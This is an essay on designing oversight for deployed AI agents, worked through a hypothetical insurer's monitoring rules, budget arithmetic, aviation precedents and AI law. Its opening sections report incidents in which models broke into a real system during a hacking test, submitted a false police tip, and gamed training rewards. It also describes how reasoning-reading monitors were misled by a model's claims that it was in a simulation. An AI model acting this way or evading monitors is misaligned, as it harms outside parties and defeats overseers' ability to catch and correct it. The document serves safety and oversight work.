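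Anthropic collected the evidence but failed to review it, so collecting more data would not have been enough. For the same reason, the case does not show that outcome-only monitoring causes break-ins. It is also weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because these models were instructed to hack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products.

### A false tip to the police

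On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They said that technology companies must take steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

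Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, but the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The false tip was a near miss, and a spam filter that Anthropic did not control prevented the harm. The police never saw the tip, so Anthropic could not have relied on a complaint from them to learn of it.

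### Where warnings disappear

A warning has to pass through several steps before it changes anything, and an organization can lose it at any of them.

| Step | How people lose the warning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | They keep no data | The insurer has no file-access log |
| Review | They keep the data but do not look at it | Anthropic's evaluation transcripts |
| Interpret | They treat the warning as normal or as a false alarm | Damaged seals on the space shuttle |
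| Pass on | They do not tell the people who decide | The GPT-4o testers' concerns, if these never entered the formal results |
| Act | Leaders hear the warning and carry on | BP's audits before the Texas City explosion |
| Learn | They blame one person and leave the cause in place | A dismissed reviewer's successor inherits the same backlog |

A strict outcome-only rule loses warnings at the first step. Replacing the rule fixes that step but none of the others.

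In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the third step. After several space shuttle flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle had returned safely each time, so they gradually accepted more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On January 28, 1986, a seal failed after a very cold night, and all seven astronauts aboard Challenger died. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, so stricter enforcement would probably not have saved the crew.

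Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's training. Automated monitors flagged some training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, for flaws such as rewarding the model for cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects such lapses may have contributed to its incidents. The reviewers may have grown used to the flaws, or may have had too much to do, since Anthropic says it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

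An organization can measure this problem by having a second person check some of the dismissed alerts. Suppose the insurer's staff dismiss 200 alerts in a month, and a colleague who does not know the first verdict reviews 50 of them, chosen at random. If five are correct warnings, the staff have probably dismissed about 20 real ones, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 7 to 44.

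Reviewers should also look at an agent's actions before reading its explanation. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the worst one because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

For the fourth step, an organization needs people who readily report errors and near misses, including their own. James Reason, whose work on latent conditions influenced HSE's guide, called this a reporting culture. Staff also need a way to send a warning past managers who disagree with it. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the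 final decision did not know about the engineers' original recommendation.

Blameless review helps at the last step. Reviewers assume that people did what seemed sensible at the time, and ask why it seemed sensible. Anthropic cites this approach when it says that many factors contributed to the incidents but that it is planning its fixes as if it alone were responsible. The approach can do harm if it lets leaders avoid responsibility, so each fix still needs a named person and a deadline. Deliberate concealment should remain a disciplinary matter.

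A review's first explanation can be wrong too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. Anthropic could correct the explanation only because it still had the transcripts.

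### Evidence about safety culture in AI companies

Most evidence about how AI companies treat internal warnings comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that in February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These decisions were expensive, and Anthropic made them before anyone knew about the break-ins, so it could change its plans in response to warnings. But these were large, visible efforts, and the dismissed flags suggest that routine warnings were not always taken as seriously.

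Outside reviewers can provide better evidence if they have enough access and freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the evaluators saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact the review, but METR could tell readers whether it had.

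Neither review investigated the break-ins. METR has a separate agreement to investigate them, initially for eight weeks, which lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a further expansion of METR's access to the company's internal systems. Unlike transcripts of the models' work, interviews with employees could show whether anyone had raised concerns about the tests before July.

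In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A threshold cannot reliably trigger a response if careful people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Before adopting one, an organization can have two people apply it to the same ten past cases and compare their answers.

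### A rule to replace outcome-only monitoring

An organization could adopt this rule in place of the strict one:

We keep a signal if a written entry names the hazard it could reveal, the person responsible for the signal, the threshold for action, the response, and the date of the next review.

The rule does not require a link to a business result, so the insurer could keep a file-access log. The rule also applies to business metrics. The resolution rate would easily qualify as a signal of outages, and its entry would show that it does not signal false confirmations.

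Here is how the insurer might fill in the entry for its file-access log:

| Part of the entry | The insurer's choice |
|---|---|
| Signal | A log of every customer file the agent opens, which software compares with the customer in the conversation |
| Hazard | The agent opens the files of people who have nothing to do with the conversation |
| Owner | The head of customer privacy, by name, with a named deputy |
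| Threshold | One confirmed case starts an investigation; ten confirmed cases in a day, or ten unreviewed flags in an hour, stop the agent's file searches |
| Response | The engineer on duty turns off file searches within 15 minutes, people take over the affected conversations, and the owner decides which customers to notify |
| Review date | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the agent's model, tools or permissions change |

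Suppose the software flags 300 conversations a month. The agent had a good reason in 200 of them, such as a car accident involving two customers, and no good reason in the other 100. At five minutes each, staff would need 25 hours a month to check all 300. The 100 cases without a good reason average about 3.3 a day, so chance alone would produce a day with ten or more about once a year.

This threshold catches sudden changes, but 100 privacy breaches a month is still unacceptable, and a manager who treated that number as normal would be normalizing deviance. The investigations should reduce the number, and the threshold should fall with it. If engineers cut it to ten a month, the insurer could stop file searches after three breaches in a day and still expect fewer than two false alarms a year. The owner should be able to lower the threshold, but only someone outside the team should be able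 to raise it, and they should give a written reason.

An alarm can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, points out that Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* that month that one of its automated filters had contained a gap for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists another failure from the same document, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. The insurer could test its alarm once a week by having a test agent open a fictional customer's file without a reason and checking that the flag reaches the owner.

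### Who can stop the agent

The engineer on duty should be able to turn off any of the agent's permissions without asking anyone. Restarting should require approval from two people, the owner of the signal and someone whose bonus does not depend on the agent's results. Otherwise, the people who were reluctant to stop the agent may also be the ones pushing to restart it.

The insurer can tolerate stopping file searches by mistake. If a fifth of its conversations need a search, an hour without searches sends about 280 conversations to human staff. At six minutes each, those conversations would take about 28 hours of staff time in total.

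The agent also needs a way to stop itself. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in the January incident, the model made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting. It then broke into a real system, and the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget. The insurer's agent should always be able to hand a conversation to a person, and engineers should test that the handover works.

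If the owner of a signal does not respond within an hour, the alert should go to the deputy and then to the head of operations. The insurer also needs a procedure for testers who still object to an update after it has passed the targeted test:

1. The tester writes down what harm they expect and what evidence would change their mind.
2. The manager in charge of the launch replies in writing.
3. If they still disagree, the tester can go to a risk officer outside the product team, who may delay the launch by up to a week.
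4. A month after launch, someone checks the tester's prediction against real conversations.

The last step records how often a tester's unease turns out to be justified, information that OpenAI's account of GPT-4o lacks. After 30 or 40 objections, the insurer would have a rough idea of how much weight to give them.

### Reporting near misses

Suppose the insurer's agent emails a medical file to the wrong address and the message bounces. The employee who notices should be able to report it in a few minutes by answering three questions: what happened, what could have happened, and what prevented it. The third answer is often the most useful because it distinguishes a working safeguard, such as the insurer's own software blocking the message, from luck, such as the address not existing.

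Staff should be able to report anonymously, and nobody should face discipline for an honest mistake they report. Someone should reply to each named report within two working days and publish a monthly list of the changes that reports led to, since people stop reporting when nothing happens.

Managers should not set a target for fewer reports, because the easiest way to meet it is to discourage reporting. A rise from 5 to 40 reports a month might mean that the agent has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to speak up. Automatic counts, such as the number of unauthorized changes that the permission check blocks, can help show which is happening. If reports rise while those counts stay level, staff are probably reporting a larger share of incidents.

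The procedure should also cover people outside the company. When the insurer confirms that its agent has affected someone else's system or records, it could commit to telling them within three working days. Anthropic took about that long to contact the affected organizations after it found the July incidents. Most of the total delay came earlier, before anyone had looked for the incidents.

### Keeping transcripts and protecting privacy

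If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found the January incident in August. The insurer has a similar reason to keep transcripts and tool logs for a year, because a customer may not discover a false confirmation until long after the conversation. It should keep transcripts under investigation until the investigation ends.

A year of conversations contains the medical and financial details of a great many people, so a theft of the archive could do more harm than the faults it helps to find. The insurer can reduce the danger in several ways:

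- Before storage, software replaces names, addresses and account numbers with codes, and only the privacy office holds the key.
- Reviewers work with the coded version and request a customer's identity only when they need to contact that customer.
- The system logs every transcript that a reviewer opens, and someone outside the review team checks this log each month.
- Software deletes transcripts automatically at the end of the year, including backup copies.

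Codes do not make a conversation anonymous, because a description of an unusual illness or a fire in a small town may still identify the customer. The insurer should therefore limit the number of reviewers and prevent them from copying transcripts elsewhere.

European Union data protection law requires a specific purpose for keeping personal data and forbids keeping it longer than that purpose requires. The written entries help meet these requirements because each one states a purpose. The possibility that data might be useful someday would not be enough under either the law or the rule.

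### What could go wrong with the new rule

Every entry can produce flags, and there may be more than staff can handle. The insurer's checks for false confirmations, disclosed medical details and opened files would already take about 325 hours a month, or two full-time jobs. If 50 flags arrive each day and staff can check only 40, the backlog reaches 300 after a month, and a new flag waits more than a week. Tired reviewers then have a reason to dismiss flags quickly, as may have happened at Anthropic.

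The insurer should therefore estimate the review time before it approves an entry. If a backlog still develops, it can add reviewers, check a random share of the flags or openly raise a threshold. It can also slow down the process that produces the flags, as Anthropic did when it froze its training environments. The worst response is to leave the thresholds alone and let reviewers quietly lower their standards.

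The rule could also produce complete paperwork without improving safety. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what organizations do in the name of safety from how safe their operations are. They argue that much safety work serves other purposes, such as showing regulators and customers that the organization cares. With colleagues, they have also described "safety clutter", procedures that accumulate and persist without making anyone safer. An insurer with 40 complete entries could look well protected even if no engineer had ever turned off the agent's file searches.

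This objection is serious because people can easily fill in a five-box form and forget it. A drill is a better test than an audit of the forms. Four times a year, someone could trigger an alarm without warning and time the response. If the entry says file searches will stop within 15 minutes, but stopping them takes three hours in the drill, the insurer can't rely on the written procedure as a safeguard.

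Review dates help to remove clutter, but the insurer also needs the right test for what to remove. A year without alarms is not a sufficient reason to delete an entry, because the signal may be useless or the hazard may be rare. The owner should delete an entry if the hazard no longer exists, if another signal covers the hazard better, or if the signal keeps failing drills and nobody will repair it.

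Monitoring an AI system also means monitoring the people who work with it. The insurer's transcripts include conversations that human staff take over, and its tool logs show which engineer changed a prompt. Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of its advanced agents, which presumably captures much of its employees' work. If managers used such records to rate individuals, staff would have a reason to avoid the monitored tools and keep quiet about mistakes. The insurer should adopt a written rule against that use, except in investigations of deliberate misconduct, and tell staff what it records.

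### Time for hazards that nobody has listed

The rule's biggest weakness is that it requires someone to name a hazard first. In January 2026, Anthropic had apparently not listed the risk that a supposedly sealed test would lead to a break-in at a real company. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. Under a literal reading of the rule, nobody could have justified keeping the transcripts to check for that risk.

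The insurer can solve this by giving its transcripts an entry of their own:

| Part of the entry | The insurer's choice |
|---|---|
| Signal | Stored transcripts and tool logs |
| Hazard | Harmful behavior that no other entry covers |
| Owner | The head of open-ended review, who does not report to the product team |
| Threshold | Any conduct that two reviewers agree is worrying |
| Response | Within two weeks, the owner writes a new entry or records why none is necessary |
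| Review date | Once a year |

This entry needs a fixed number of hours, or more urgent work will take up its time. The insurer could set aside 60 hours a month, about 16% of its total review time. Reviewers would spend 50 of those hours on the monthly random sample of 1,000 conversations. They would use the other ten to search the insurer's records whenever another organization disclosed a new kind of incident, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. If a first scan that used little compute kept the same share of records as Anthropic's did, an AI reviewer would have to read about 230,000 of the year's 12 million conversations.

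If the reviewers catch the faults that the owner plants to test them but find nothing new in a year, the insurer might reduce the budget. It should not cut the budget to zero, because an unlisted behavior could still be occurring as often as 250 times a month even if the reviewers found no problems in 12,000 conversations.

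## Making the case for monitoring with no early payoff

In a year without incidents, the insurer's reviewers may find nothing serious, and whoever approves the next budget will ask what the company got for its money. The lack of incidents doesn't show whether the reviews prevented harm or were never needed.

The monitoring described so far would cost the insurer about $250,000 a year. Most of this is review time, since 385 hours a month at $40 an hour comes to about $185,000. Daily probes add about $15,000, and the other $50,000 pays for storage, AI graders and drills. Suppose this monitoring halves a 2% yearly chance of a $40 million loss, such as a leak of thousands of medical files that leads to fines, compensation and lost customers:

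- Expected loss without monitoring: 0.02 × $40 million = $800,000 a year
- Expected loss with monitoring: 0.01 × $40 million = $400,000 a year
- Average saving: $400,000 a year, or $150,000 more than the monitoring costs
- Break-even chance: $250,000 ÷ (0.5 × $40 million) = 1.25% a year

Monitoring is a good investment on these numbers, but it would usually look like a waste in a yearly review of results. The insurer would have about a 90% chance of going five years with no such loss without monitoring (0.98⁵ = 0.904), and about a 95% chance with it. After five years, the manager would most likely see $1.25 million spent and no visible benefit.

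The manager could learn little about the risk from those five quiet years. If the manager had thought the yearly chance of a loss was equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, five years without one should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 48%. Comparing companies would not help much either. To show statistically that monitoring cuts the yearly chance from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 company-years of records with monitoring and as many without it.

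*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) reports, from more than a dozen case studies, that companies tended to reward people who rescued troubled projects over people who prevented the trouble. When managers cut maintenance, output rose at once because staff had more time to produce, and the damage appeared only later. Likewise, the insurer could free 385 hours next month by cutting its reviews, and its dashboard would not change. The insurer's position is worse in one respect, because neglected machines break down within months or years, while a 2% yearly risk takes 50 years on average to cause a loss.

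A budget request therefore needs arguments that do not depend on last year's results. The five available arguments are expected loss, the value of information, other uses of the data, an agreed limit on risk, and legal duty.

### Expected loss when nobody knows the odds

The 2% and the claim that monitoring would halve it are both guesses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors can miss a lot, so the insurer should try a range of values for both numbers. The table shows the average yearly gain or loss after paying for the monitoring, if the incident would cost $40 million.

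| Yearly chance without monitoring | Monitoring prevents 20% of incidents | Prevents 50% | Prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$210,000 | −$150,000 | −$90,000 |
| 2% | −$90,000 | +$150,000 | +$390,000 |
| 5% | +$150,000 | +$750,000 | +$1,350,000 |

The gains in the bottom row are much larger than the losses in the top row, so the insurer should average over the possible risks instead of using only the most likely one. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 70% probability that the yearly chance is 0.5% and a 30% probability that it is 5%. The average is 1.85%, so monitoring that halves the risk saves an average of $370,000 a year, but a manager who used only the 0.5% figure would reject it.

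The same arithmetic can justify almost any request, because adding a 0.1% annual chance of a billion-dollar disaster raises the expected loss by $1 million a year. The insurer can guard against this by having people outside the monitoring team make the estimates and by including the break-even chance in the request. Managers who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 5% don't need to resolve it, because monitoring that halves the risk pays for itself at either figure. A disagreement between 0.5% and 2% is worth resolving because the break-even chance lies between them.

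An average also gives one loss of $40 million the same weight as 40 losses of $1 million, even though the single loss is worse for a company it could bankrupt. The insurer's customers pay more in premiums than they expect to claim, because one large loss would hurt them more than many small payments. For the same reason, the insurer might reasonably spend more on monitoring than it expects the monitoring to save.

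### What a signal is worth to a decision

The value of information is how much knowing a signal's reading improves a decision, on average. If no possible reading would change the decision, the signal has no value, however accurate it is.

Suppose that 5% of the insurer's updates have a serious fault, that launching a faulty one costs $1 million, and that delaying any update costs $60,000. Without a test, the insurer should launch, since that costs $50,000 on average. Now suppose a test catches 80% of faulty updates and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and the insurer delays every update that the test flags:

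- Faults that the test misses: 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 million = $10,000
- Delays: (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) × $60,000 = $8,100
- Value of the test: $50,000 − $18,100 = $31,900 per update

The insurer should buy the test if it costs less than that. But suppose a delay cost $400,000, perhaps because of a contract deadline. About 30% of the updates that the test flags are faulty, so launching a flagged update would cost about $296,000 on average, less than the delay. The insurer should then launch regardless of the test result, so it should not pay for the test.

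A test is also worthless if the manager in charge would ignore the result. By this standard, BP got little value from its audits before the Texas City explosion, although the auditors were right about the danger. An approver can check for this problem by asking what the manager would do about a bad result. This is one reason the rule in "Turning warnings into decisions" requires a written response for each signal.

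This argument works badly for stored transcripts, such as Anthropic's records of its hacking tests, because nobody can say in advance which decision they might change. The insurer can only guess at their value, so a small fixed budget for open-ended review is easier to defend than an estimate of that value.

### Other uses for the same data

Engineers can use transcripts and tool logs to find ordinary bugs, and fraud investigators can use them to look for customers who tell the agent different stories about the same accident. Suppose these uses save the insurer $100,000 a year. Monitoring then needs to save only $150,000 a year by preventing the large loss, so the break-even chance falls from 1.25% to 0.75%.

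Airlines have relied on this argument for decades. Many record data on ordinary flights and use software to find deviations from set limits, such as an unusually fast descent. Analysts then look for the causes and try to correct them before they lead to a crash. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the US General Accounting Office, says that about 33 foreign and four US airlines had such programs. One airline confirmed that its pilots were descending too fast toward a particular runway and traced the problem to an air traffic control procedure that brought planes in too high. The Federal Aviation Administration then had the approach changed.

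GAO published these yearly estimates from an FAA contractor:

| | 15 aircraft | 50 aircraft | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the program | $483,500 | $759,000 | $1,267,000 |
| Savings on fuel and engine maintenance | $445,800 | $1,486,000 | $2,972,000 |
| Savings from fewer accidents | $49,500 | $165,000 | $330,000 |
| Net saving | $11,800 | $892,000 | $2,035,000 |

For 50 aircraft, safety made up only 10% of the savings. The contractor assumed that the program would reduce accident costs by 1%. Its baseline was two aircraft lost per million departures, at $150 million per aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 50 would lose an aircraft about once in nine years, and the program would prevent one loss in about 900 years, which is too rare for any airline to confirm from its own record.

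Counting only safety benefits, the program would have paid for itself by preventing 4.6% of accident losses. Nobody had shown that it could do this, though the goal may be modest for a program that finds and fixes dangerous approaches. GAO could not verify any of the estimates because the contractor had not finished its study.

Evidence on the side benefits has kept growing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2024 that small operators at its events had described lower fuel and maintenance costs, though some found the equipment expensive. SKYbrary's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, an aviation safety reference page, lists similar savings. Most of these reports come from people who already favored monitoring.

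The safety benefit of flight-data monitoring is still hard to isolate. According to the helicopter magazine Vertical, the fatality rate in US commercial air travel fell by 83% in the first decade of a safety program that airlines and the FAA founded in 1998. But the program also analyzed accidents and introduced many kinds of safety measures, so the decline cannot be attributed to flight-data monitoring alone.

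Side benefits are useful to the insurer, but they should not determine what it records. An airline interested only in fuel might stop recording some of the data that reveals dangerous landings. The insurer's fraud investigators would want the claims data, but perhaps nobody outside the privacy office would ask for the file-access log. If the insurer kept only the logs that had other uses, it would be back to outcome-only monitoring. New uses can also harm customers' privacy, so each one needs its own approval.

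### When an unmeasured benefit counts as zero

The FAA did not require smaller US operators to adopt flight-data monitoring. In 2014, it considered a requirement for helicopter air ambulances and estimated that over ten years the rule would cost $20.4 million and bring $0 in benefits. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the FAA had told the NTSB in 2013 that new regulations needed to have "a positive economic cost-benefit to society".

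The FAA agreed that more flight data would be useful, but it could not put a number on the benefit. The NTSB disagreed that there was no measurable benefit and pointed to seven accidents between 2000 and 2015 that killed 53 people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a typical order of magnitude in US rulemaking, the air ambulance rule would have needed to prevent about two deaths in ten years to justify its cost. The comparison is imperfect because the seven accidents involved a wider group of operators, including charter airlines, and monitoring might not have prevented them.

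In 2017, a cargo plane crashed in Charleston, West Virginia, during an unstable approach. It carried no recorder that could support a monitoring program, so investigators used old air traffic control data and airport security video. They found that the same crew had repeatedly broken the company's landing procedures during the previous three months, which monitoring might have caught.

Other countries were quicker to adopt flight-data monitoring. Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) reported that it would become an international standard for operators of some commercial aircraft in January 2005. A budget committee at the insurer should at least avoid entering the benefit as zero, as the FAA did. If nobody can estimate the benefit, the request can include a range or a break-even figure.

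### A limit on risk, set before the return

An organization can also decide that some risks are too high to accept, however much money it would save by accepting them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly chance of death of one in 1,000 as roughly the most that any group of workers should face from their jobs, and one in 10,000 as the limit for the public. Below those limits, companies must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

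*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how organizations usually set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they identify and analyze particular risks. This order matters because a manager who already knows the price of a safeguard can choose a risk limit that makes the safeguard unnecessary.

Suppose the insurer's board decides that it will accept at most a 1% yearly chance of leaking more than 1,000 medical files. If the current chance is 2%, the company has to reduce it, even if doing so costs more than the expected saving. It could add monitoring, restrict the agent's access or stop using it for medical claims. Buying insurance would not count, because it covers the cost of a leak without making one less likely.

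Boards can misuse limits too. A board might pick 1% because it sounds strict, or set the limit so low that the company spends millions to prevent a minor harm. No one can check a 1% yearly chance by waiting for leaks, either. The insurer would have to translate the limit into something staff can count, such as wrongly opened files each month, and then monitor that count to find out whether it was within the limit. This is probably the best argument for a board that already believes the hazard is serious, but it will not persuade a board that doesn't.

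### Why companies tend to spend too little

The $40 million in the example is the insurer's own loss. If the leak did $40 million of damage but the insurer had to pay only $15 million of it, monitoring would save the insurer an average of $150,000 a year. That is less than monitoring costs, although it would still save everyone affected, including the insurer, a combined average of $400,000 a year.

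Sometimes a company even profits from the harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers the agent misleads each month miss their deadlines, and each would have received $2,000. The insurer keeps $200,000 a month that it should have paid out. Fixing the problem would raise its payments by $2.4 million a year, almost ten times the cost of monitoring, which would look like a loss on a dashboard. The insurer owes this money, so the request should present it as a debt rather than as a cost of monitoring.

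Competition adds to the problem. Rao and colleagues report that one participant at the NIST workshops said developers need customers to ask for monitoring, since customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for an extra feature. Others said that companies lack rules or incentives to make them worry about harm to people, and that a "move fast and break things" mindset exists even in high-stakes fields. Participants also said that thorough monitoring had a significant cost, particularly when agents perform long tasks, and that qualified staff were hard to hire. One described waiting months for internal approval of studies that were exempt from human-subjects rules.

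These opinions do not show the amount of monitoring that companies forgo. A rival with no monitoring would have only a small cost advantage over the insurer, because $250,000 spread over 12 million conversations is about two cents each. The pressure would be stronger on a company that has to slow down releases or pay people to review long tasks.

Companies may also worry that their own records will help someone sue them, as airlines did about flight data. GAO describes two lawsuits in which airlines asked federal courts to protect similar safety records. Both courts refused to recognize a general privilege for a company's criticism of itself, but one limited how the opposing party could use the documents, and the other created a narrower privilege for a reporting program that American Airlines ran with the FAA. GAO knew of no case in which anyone had yet demanded the flight data itself.

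Regulators reduced the fear in other ways. The FAA promised not to punish airlines or pilots based on data from these programs, and Congress restricted the release of safety information that companies shared voluntarily. Airlines agreed with pilots' unions to remove names, usually within seven days. The FAA also spent $5.5 million on a three-year trial in which it bought recorders for 45 aircraft. AI companies have no widely used equivalent, and Sidhu and colleagues note that no system for collecting near misses is widely adopted.

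Keeping no records is a poor defense, because customers keep their own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had a screenshot of a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Avoiding awards that small will not cover the cost of much monitoring, and people who never discover that a chatbot misled them will not sue. A company faces greater legal risk if its records show it knew of a fault and did nothing, which is a good reason to act on warnings.

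Insurers could reward monitoring by charging less for liability coverage. GAO expected flight-data monitoring to lower premiums eventually, but the contractor's estimates don't include a separate figure for that saving. A company that wants to count this benefit should ask its insurer for quotes with and without monitoring, and enter zero until it has them.

### What the law requires

Legal duties can make up for some of these weak incentives. The main AI laws divide the duties between the companies that develop a system and those that use it, which the European Union's AI Act calls providers and deployers.

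| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyze data on how the system performs in use, under a written plan | December 2, 2027, for most listed uses, such as hiring; August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | The same dates |
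| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Test the models, reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Since January 2026 |

The two later dates come from a 2026 amendment. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, says the amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems and took effect on July 27. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying since August 2, 2026, to providers of AI in some regulated products, which is hard to reconcile with a simple postponement. A company that makes such products should ask a lawyer before assuming that it has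 until 2028.

The postponement did not cover general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Developers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document them, while developers of the most powerful models must track and report incidents.

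The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. A medical file that bounces back from a wrong address would probably not qualify. Providers of high-risk systems will have 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

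SB 53 requires developers to report three kinds of actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act defines reportable incidents the same way.

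The insurer has few duties under these laws. It has not trained a frontier model, and an agent that answers questions and files claims is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. An agent that assessed risk or set prices for individuals in life or health insurance would be high-risk. Mills points out that a company takes on a provider's duties when it puts someone else's system to a high-risk use, so the insurer could take on those duties by changing what it uses its agent for.

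Breach-notice requirements in other laws and contracts may matter more. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify a regulator after it learns of a personal data breach. An employer that buys health coverage for its staff might demand similar notice in its contract. These requirements are strong reasons to keep a file-access log, because the company cannot describe a breach without knowing which files the agent opened.

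A reporting deadline can also discourage monitoring if it starts only when the company discovers the incident, because a company that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report. Legal duty is therefore a good argument for the minimum monitoring a law requires, but a weak argument for doing more.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Even if monitoring saves more than it costs, something else might save more. The insurer could restrict the agent to files that belong to the customer in the conversation, test updates for longer or release them more slowly. Here are invented figures for the same 2% chance of a $40 million loss, with each measure on its own:

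| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk it removes | Average yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict file access | $100,000 | One-half | $400,000 |
| Monitoring | $250,000 | One-half | $400,000 |
| Longer testing | $150,000 | One-quarter | $200,000 |
| Slower releases | $300,000 | One-fifth | $160,000 |

On these figures, the objection is right. The insurer should restrict file access first, because doing so saves as much as monitoring for less than half the price. That lowers the yearly chance to 1%, and monitoring that halves the remaining chance saves only $200,000, which is less than it costs. A request that adds up the savings in the table therefore overstates the total.

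But the insurer would not know whether the restrictions worked. Anthropic and OpenAI were both wrong about how well they had isolated their models. Suppose the insurer's restrictions have a 20% chance of failing unnoticed. A failure would add $400,000 a year to the expected loss, so a check that caught it promptly would be worth up to $80,000 a year. If comparing the file-access log with the customers in each conversation cost $30,000, the insurer should pay for both the restrictions and the comparison.

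The rest of the monitoring program needs a separate justification. Its benefits, $200,000 from preventing the loss and $100,000 from debugging and fraud detection, would still exceed its cost by $50,000, though a small change in any estimate could reverse that. If the cost exceeded the benefits, the insurer could reduce the program to the cheapest checks on its most important safeguards.

Monitoring may also find hazards that nobody has listed and that access limits and tests for known faults may not address. This is a reason to keep some open-ended review, such as the insurer's 60 hours a month, but it doesn't show how much is enough, because the same argument would support a budget ten times as large.

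Monitoring also improves the comparison. The percentages in the table are guesses, and the insurer would learn which ones are wrong partly by watching how its agent behaves. An organization with no monitoring has little basis for saying its money would do more good elsewhere.

### A one-page budget request

The insurer's request might look like this. It assumes that the board approves the file-access restrictions first.

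| Item | What the request says |
|---|---|
| Amount | $250,000 for one year: $185,000 for review, $15,000 for probes, and $50,000 for storage, graders and drills |
| Main hazard | A leak of thousands of medical files, at a cost of about $40 million |
| Limit on risk | At most a 1% yearly chance of leaking more than 1,000 medical files, set by the board in January |
| Expected saving from prevention | About $200,000 a year, with a range of $20,000 to $800,000: a yearly chance of 0.25% to 2.5% after the restrictions, of which monitoring removes 20% to 80% |
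| Other uses | About $100,000 a year from debugging and fraud detection |
| Break-even | A 0.75% yearly chance of the leak, if monitoring halves it and the other uses deliver their savings |
| Decisions it could change | Whether to turn off file searches, delay an update or contact affected customers |
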